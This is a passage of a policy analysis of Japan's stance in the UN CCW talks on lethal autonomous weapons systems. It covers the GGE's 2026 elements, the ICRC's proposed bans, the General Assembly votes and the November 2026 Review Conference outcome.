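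### The GGE's elements of September 2026

The elements that the GGE adopted on 4 September 2026 start from a description of LAWS close to Japan's. It covers a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, without a human operator intervening. According to 日本時事新聞, it excludes attacks in which the people planning or carrying them out choose the specific target and the timing. The chair, Robert in den Bosch, explained in a United Nations transcript that this exclusion also applies when people choose a specific group, such as a particular enemy formation. If they choose only a class of targets, such as tanks, and the machine decides which tanks to attack, the weapon still counts as LAWS.

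In den Bosch added that a weapon's capability matters, not its purpose or main function, and that the GGE had considered and rejected proposals based on purpose. This standard is broader than Japan's 2019 suggestion to concentrate on weapons designed to kill people. Japan's 2024 description also depends on what a weapon can do, so Japan could accept the GGE's version without much difficulty.

The breadth could cause another problem for Japan. Earlier drafts required the technology to be "functionally integrated" with the weapon, but the adopted text requires only that the parts operate together. The legal scholar Aurel Sari argues in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that sensors and data-processing systems might therefore count as parts of a weapon because they could contribute to its targeting. States might then have to include them in legal reviews.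 In den Bosch thought the new wording meant the same as the old, but if Sari is right, the elements extend further towards general-purpose technology than Japan wanted.

The GGE agreed on less than Japan had proposed on prohibitions. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, a November 2024 draft included a ban on systems without context-appropriate human control and judgment. This was close to the second part of Japan's proposed prohibition. But the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) said the GGE could not agree on the content of bans and restrictions and only confirmed general principles of IHL, 日本時事新聞 reported. If so, the elements contain no equivalent of Japan's proposed ban on weapons without human involvement.

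The elements require "control and human judgment" to ensure compliance with the law. The earlier phrase was "human judgment and control", and in the new order "human" no longer clearly describes the control. According to a United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the earlier wording but accepted the change because the text explains that humans exercise the control. Italy described that control as direct or indirect. Turkey stated for the record that the phrase sets no legal standard beyond existing IHL and does not require constant, direct control. Japan does not ask for constant control either, but under its proposed ban, a lack of human involvement would be a reason to prohibit a weapon.

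The practical measures are much closer to Japan's. They include a responsible chain of command, limits on target types, duration, area and scale, ways to deactivate weapons where feasible, and precautions against bias and excessive trust in machines. However, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* shows France and the United States saying afterwards that the review of modified weapons still needed work. Japan and its partners had included a rule on such reviews in 2022. In den Bosch had also removed a paragraph that, according to Austria, dealt with manufacturing.

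Japan said little in public about these differences. In 2025 it again sponsored the draft articles and asked the CCW's parties for effective rules. On 3 September 2026 its delegate called the latest draft of the elements a "solid path to consensus" and was "broadly supportive", according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Japan had "some preferences" but did not name them, and it urged others to concentrate on necessary changes that could win consensus. The paragraphs on the human role went to an informal meeting that evening, where Japan may have argued for its own wording. The following week Japan praised the common ground in the adopted report but did not mention its proposed ban.

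### The Red Cross's proposed bans

The ICRC wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict. In its August *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC called the July draft a strong enough basis for treaty negotiations but asked for several additions.

The ICRC's main argument against autonomous weapons that target people is that someone's legal protection can change within seconds. A soldier is a lawful target while fighting, but not after surrendering or being put out of action by wounds. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which an autonomous weapon could attack people without a significant risk of violating international humanitarian law. It also fears that armed groups or criminals would acquire such weapons, and that police would use them even though human rights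 law allows force only when absolutely necessary.

The ICRC would limit autonomous weapons' attacks on objects to those that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. It gives the example of a civilian bus that briefly carries soldiers. A weapon programmed to attack the bus might strike after the soldiers have left and the bus has returned to normal service, whereas a tank is much less likely to become a civilian object. The GGE's December 2025 draft contained this restriction, but the July draft did not.

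The case against unpredictable weapons is based on the rule against indiscriminate attacks. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) says that users of autonomous weapons probably "will not know who or what will be struck, or when and where". The July draft would have banned using LAWS when their effects could not be anticipated and limited as IHL requires. The ICRC said afterwards that this ban had broad support but was missing from the final text.

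Japan's position on unpredictable weapons is close to the ICRC's. Under Article 1 of the joint draft, states may develop autonomous weapons only if their effects can be anticipated and controlled as distinction and proportionality require. The two positions would exclude much the same weapons, but the ICRC wants a binding prohibition, while Japan and its partners offered the article as a clarification of existing law.

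Japan and the ICRC differ more over weapons that target people. The first part of Japan's prohibition depends on whether a weapon can be used lawfully, so it could allow even a weapon with few lawful uses. A gun that fires automatically at anyone who enters a closed military zone might pass this test if commanders could reliably keep civilians out and the gun could recognise surrender. The ICRC would still ban the gun because it doubts that such conditions hold in real fighting.

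Japan prefers a test based on lawful use because autonomy is a matter of degree and some autonomous functions can improve compliance with international humanitarian law. It also says that states can discuss which functions make a weapon unlawful without first agreeing on a definition of lethal autonomous weapons systems. If a commander misuses a weapon that can be used lawfully, Japan would consider the attack illegal, but not the weapon.

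Japan's objections to definitions based on autonomy do not count against the ICRC's proposal to ban autonomous weapons that target people, because that ban depends on the target and states could apply it without measuring degrees of autonomy. Japan's better argument is that a complete ban would also exclude weapons that might reduce civilian deaths. Whether that benefit outweighs the ICRC's concerns depends on how well such weapons can recognise surrender and injury in battle, and Japan offers no evidence on this in its paper.

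## Why Japan wants consensus rules inside the CCW

Japan wants the CCW's parties to settle the rules on LAWS by consensus, although it could pursue its proposed ban through a treaty among willing states. In its May 2024 paper, Japan argues that these rules will be effective only if they are universal, which requires the states with advanced military technology to take part. The main military powers already belong to the CCW, and consensus presumably helps keep them there because a majority cannot impose a rule on them.

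Japan therefore puts the content of the rules before their legal form. It wrote that the outcome needs "not legal bindingness, but rather effective rules", and suggested codes of conduct, guidelines, good practices and political declarations, none of which would bind a state as a treaty does. Japan neither rules out a treaty in the paper nor asks for one.

This argument depends on what "effective" means, which Japan does not define. A guideline that Russia follows would protect more people than a treaty that Russia refuses to join. But Russia could also accept a guideline and ignore it, and other states would then have weaker grounds to object than if it had broken a treaty.

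Japan also wants a balance between humanitarian and security considerations. Its working paper for the November 2025 meeting of the parties said this balance was becoming more important in an "extremely severe security environment" (Japan, 2025). For example, a 30-minute limit on how long a weapon may search for targets might spare civilians who arrive later, but it would also stop the weapon from waiting for a missile launcher to leave its shelter. Consensus rules guarantee that security concerns carry weight, because a state that cares most about the launcher can refuse a limit it considers too short, whatever the majority thinks.

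Outside observers have suggested more self-interested motives. The Diplomat (2019) attributed Japan's caution about a treaty to the civilian uses of AI, the strategic value of "semi-autonomous" defence systems, and the influence of American military strategy. As evidence of that influence, it cited Japan's joint development of military drones with the United States and Israel. Akimoto likewise describes a concern that regulation could hold back Japanese AI for national defence. These motives are compatible with Japan's stated reasons, since a government that plans to build autonomous weapons has cause to fear rules that bind it but not its rivals.

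### From an outcome document to "effective rules"

In March 2019, Japan thought an effective treaty was not yet possible and wanted the GGE to work towards an outcome document. That November, Takamizawa (2019) welcomed the 11 guiding principles and asked states to develop them further, particularly the one on human-machine interaction. He called for a "sense of urgency" but did not propose a legal form.

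After the Sixth Review Conference in December 2021, The Japan Times reported that Japan, the United States and other countries had "blocked any advancement" towards legally binding measures, and that the conference had ended without progress. This is the most direct accusation against Japan in the history of the talks. "Blocked" could mean a formal objection or a refusal to support a proposal. Under the consensus rule, an objection from any one other state would have stopped the measures even without Japan.

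Japan's ambassador described the same conference more favourably three months later, pointing out that its final document included, for the first time, criteria under which a weapon in the area of LAWS "must not be used" (Ogasawara, 2022). The two accounts are compatible, because states had agreed on some substance, which Japan considers most important, but had taken no step towards the treaty that the disappointed countries wanted.

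In the same speech, Ogasawara said the six states' joint principles did not conflict with the aims of countries that wanted regulation, and would be a useful reference "should LBI [legally binding instrument] negotiations be initiated". Japan wanted to go "one step at a time". These remarks are the clearest evidence that Japan does not oppose a treaty in principle. But Ogasawara did not say how much agreement would justify the next step, so Japan could keep calling for more discussion however far the talks had come.

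Russia had invaded Ukraine two weeks before the speech, and Ogasawara said that if states expected new rules to be flagrantly violated, their work "would be reduced to null". This worry is reasonable, but it also weakens Japan's argument, because Russia was already bound by the ban on indiscriminate attacks that Ogasawara accused it of ignoring. Russia's participation in making a rule therefore does not ensure that it will obey the rule.

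Japan's position on the forum and legal form changed little over the next three years. The draft articles it sponsored in 2023 expressly had no legal force. In October 2025, Ichikawa (2025) told the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, that the GGE "remains the most appropriate venue". The following month Japan asked the CCW's parties to "persistently form effective rules". It did so only in writing because the parties' meeting lasted 31 minutes and had no general debate, according to Reaching Critical Will.

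### The call for negotiations

By September 2025, many governments thought the GGE's draft was ready for negotiation. Brazil's *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025) had the support of 39 CCW parties and three observer states, but not Japan. Japan was also not among the 44 states behind *CCW/MSP/2025/WP.5* (2025), a working paper that made the same case in November.

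Joining the 42 states that said they were ready to negotiate "an instrument" would not have committed Japan to a treaty, since some of them had not endorsed a legally binding instrument. They also wanted to negotiate in the CCW, as Japan does. An alliance with the United States did not prevent governments from joining. *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* (Moyes, 2025) lists 16 NATO members among the supporters, including France and Germany. Moyes, of the campaign group Article 36, criticises Britain for praising the CCW while staying silent when it could have helped the talks advance, and the same criticism applies to Japan.

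Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counts 46 states in support of negotiations at the end of 2025, another 26 in March 2026, and 76 in total by 4 September. Seventy of the 76 were parties to the CCW, a majority of its members. Japan spoke at least five times in the March session.

On 7 September, three days after the GGE adopted its report, Japan was still asking for further discussions rather than negotiations. Ichikawa (2026) called the report a "remarkable outcome" and considered it essential to "continue substantive discussions" in the CCW, with its "major players". She hoped the Review Conference would let the GGE build on its work, and promised that Japan would "spare no efforts" towards universal rules. She did not propose a date for negotiations or a legal form, although the adoption of a shared text would have been a natural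 moment to propose the next step under Japan's step-by-step reasoning.

### The General Assembly votes

The General Assembly has put increasing pressure on the CCW. In its 2023 resolution it asked states for their views, and its December 2024 resolution led to informal consultations in 2025. The October 2025 draft resolution, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (UN General Assembly, 2025), called on the CCW's parties to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiations". Japan was not among the 21 states that submitted the draft.

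On 29 October 2026 the First Committee went further and adopted a resolution calling on the CCW to "advance to negotiations". The vote was 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions. The United States, Russia, North Korea, Israel and Belarus voted against, and China abstained, 日本時事新聞 reported. Japan was not among the five, so it voted in favour, abstained or did not vote. Its votes on the earlier resolutions, and any explanations it gave, would have to come from the UN's voting records.

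A vote for the resolution would have been consistent with Japan's choice of forum, because the resolution left the negotiations to the CCW. It would have been harder to reconcile with Ichikawa's request for further discussions seven weeks earlier. Either way, Japan did not join the United States in voting no, which is evidence that it does not simply adopt American policy on these weapons.

### Why Japan keeps LAWS apart from military AI

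Japan wants to keep talks on LAWS separate from talks on the military use of AI in general. It said in 2024 that armed forces already use AI lawfully in many ways, including in existing weapons and in software that helps people make decisions. The LAWS talks are about prohibitions and restrictions, which would not suit most of these uses. For example, a ban on systems that act without human involvement makes sense for a weapon that selects and kills human targets, but not for a program that schedules fuel deliveries.

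In its 2025 submission to the UN on military AI, Japan lists logistics, cyber security and office work as uses, alongside intelligence and command. Negotiating on all of these together with LAWS could slow the LAWS talks, since states would have to agree on every use. It could also subject ordinary military software to rules designed for weapons.

In its speeches, Japan has kept LAWS separate from other military uses of AI. Onishi (2026), Japan's parliamentary vice-minister for foreign affairs, told the Conference on Disarmament that Japan strongly supported LAWS talks in the CCW, then spoke separately of the "responsible use of AI in the military domain". In June 2026, Japan took part in UN exchanges on military AI in Geneva, where Ichikawa thanked the Netherlands and South Korea for leading the work. Those exchanges were informal, so Japan could join them without the risk that a majority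 would adopt binding rules.

But the same list of uses includes detecting and identifying targets. Suppose a program recommends a hundred targets a day and an officer approves each one in a few seconds. The system falls outside the LAWS talks because a person makes the final choice, even though the program may influence the attacks more than the officer does. If states discuss such programs only as a matter of responsible AI, the strictest rules will not apply to some of the software that most affects civilians.

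In their 2025 study for the Stockholm institute SIPRI, Blanchard and Goussac warn that states may be missing an opportunity to align the talks on military AI with those on LAWS. States could do this without merging the talks, for example by using the same standard of human judgment in both. Japan expects the talks on military AI to "complement and strengthen" those on LAWS, but it has not proposed a way to align them.

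### The Review Conference of November 2026

The GGE's mandate ended in 2026, so the Seventh Review Conference had to decide what would follow. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a new protocol within a year (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, who was to chair the committee responsible, proposed a slower timetable in a draft mandate, with a draft protocol by 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

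The United States proposed a non-binding instrument. According to 日本時事新聞, it argued that states could update such a text as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification. It also argued that no one had shown a need for new legal limits on LAWS. The first argument resembles Japan's preference for guidelines and codes of conduct. The second goes further than Japan's position, since Japan has called for an international ban on weapons without human involvement.

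| Proposal or decision | What the GGE would produce | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding instrument | First version by the end of 2029, with a report to the 2031 Review Conference | 10 a year |
| Seven-country group | A draft protocol | 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Peru's draft mandate | A draft protocol | 2028 | 15 a year |
| Decision | An instrument of undecided legal nature | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

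The conference moved away from a protocol in stages. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), an account from the closed-door talks that is sympathetic to a treaty, reports that a clear majority supported a protocol early in the week. On the Friday, states discussed a "framework protocol", which overnight became an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning, the text still said that states would "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

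The conference president, Julien Thöni, confirmed part of this. He said some countries, which he did not name, had objected to the word "negotiate" and settled on "elaborate", according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026).

The decision still goes further than the 2023 mandate, under which the GGE was collecting elements of an instrument. The GGE now has to write the instrument itself. It will examine how existing humanitarian law applies to LAWS and whether states need to codify or develop that law. Its 2028 report must recommend a legal form for the text, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol, but a single state can block that recommendation. The GGE's next session begins on 1 March 2027.

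Japan attended the conference, but 日本時事新聞 found no statement by Japan in the published documents. It is therefore unknown whether Japan supported Peru's draft, preferred the American proposal or helped to find the compromise. The talks continue in the CCW on the basis of the GGE's report, which is close to what Ichikawa had asked for in September, but this does not show that Japan influenced the result.

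### The veto and Japan's armed neighbours

Treaty supporters object that consensus lets the states with the most to lose from a rule block it. The CCW adopted its most recent protocol in 2003. Løvold believes that the November decision gives Russia and the United States a veto over any move towards binding rules there, and that states that want such rules will have to pursue them elsewhere. If Japan insists on negotiating in the CCW and by consensus, its own proposed ban also needs the approval of governments that do not want one.

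A protocol binds only the states that join it. Russia and North Korea voted against the General Assembly's call for negotiations, and China abstained. 日本時事新聞 argues that if Japan joined a protocol and these neighbours did not, Japan would have to limit its weapons while theirs remained unrestricted. The newspaper therefore considers Japan's request for effective rules reasonable, but it also asks the government to explain before March 2027 whether it will keep its position and which countries it wants the rules to include.

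Japan does risk being bound by rules that do not bind its neighbours, and consensus does not remove that risk. A state can let a protocol be adopted and then decline to join it. The CCW's parties agreed on the ban on blinding lasers, yet some of them have not joined that protocol. North Korea is not a party to the CCW, so even a protocol that every party accepted would not bind it. The non-binding guidelines that Japan has suggested would not bind its neighbours either, but they have the advantage of not leaving Japan bound alone.

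How much Japan would give up under a treaty depends on what the treaty prohibits. Japan already says it will not develop lethal weapons that operate without human involvement, so a ban on only those weapons would mainly remove its option to reverse that policy. A ban on all autonomous weapons that target people, as the ICRC proposes, could rule out weapons that Japan might want to build. The argument about neighbours is therefore much stronger against a broad treaty than against the narrow ban that Japan supports.

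Japan has also joined the conventions against antipersonnel mines and cluster munitions, which China, Russia and the United States have not joined. It presided over the mine-ban convention in 2025, and spent more than 73 million dollars on clearing mines and cluster munitions and related work in fiscal 2024. Human Rights Watch has cited these treaties as proof that Japan knows the value of an "independent and principled position". Japan could reasonably answer that autonomous weapons will matter more than mines to the future military balance in East Asia, but it would then be accepting that some treaties are useful without the major powers.

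Stop Killer Robots has pointed to a possible way around the veto within the CCW. Under Article 8 of the convention, a majority of the parties can have a conference convened to negotiate a new protocol, and the 70 parties that supported negotiations by September 2026 would be enough. The conference would still have to agree on how to adopt a text, and Russia and the United States might refuse to attend. Japan has so far been able to support both the CCW as a forum and the consent of the major powers, but this route would allow negotiations in the CCW without that consent.
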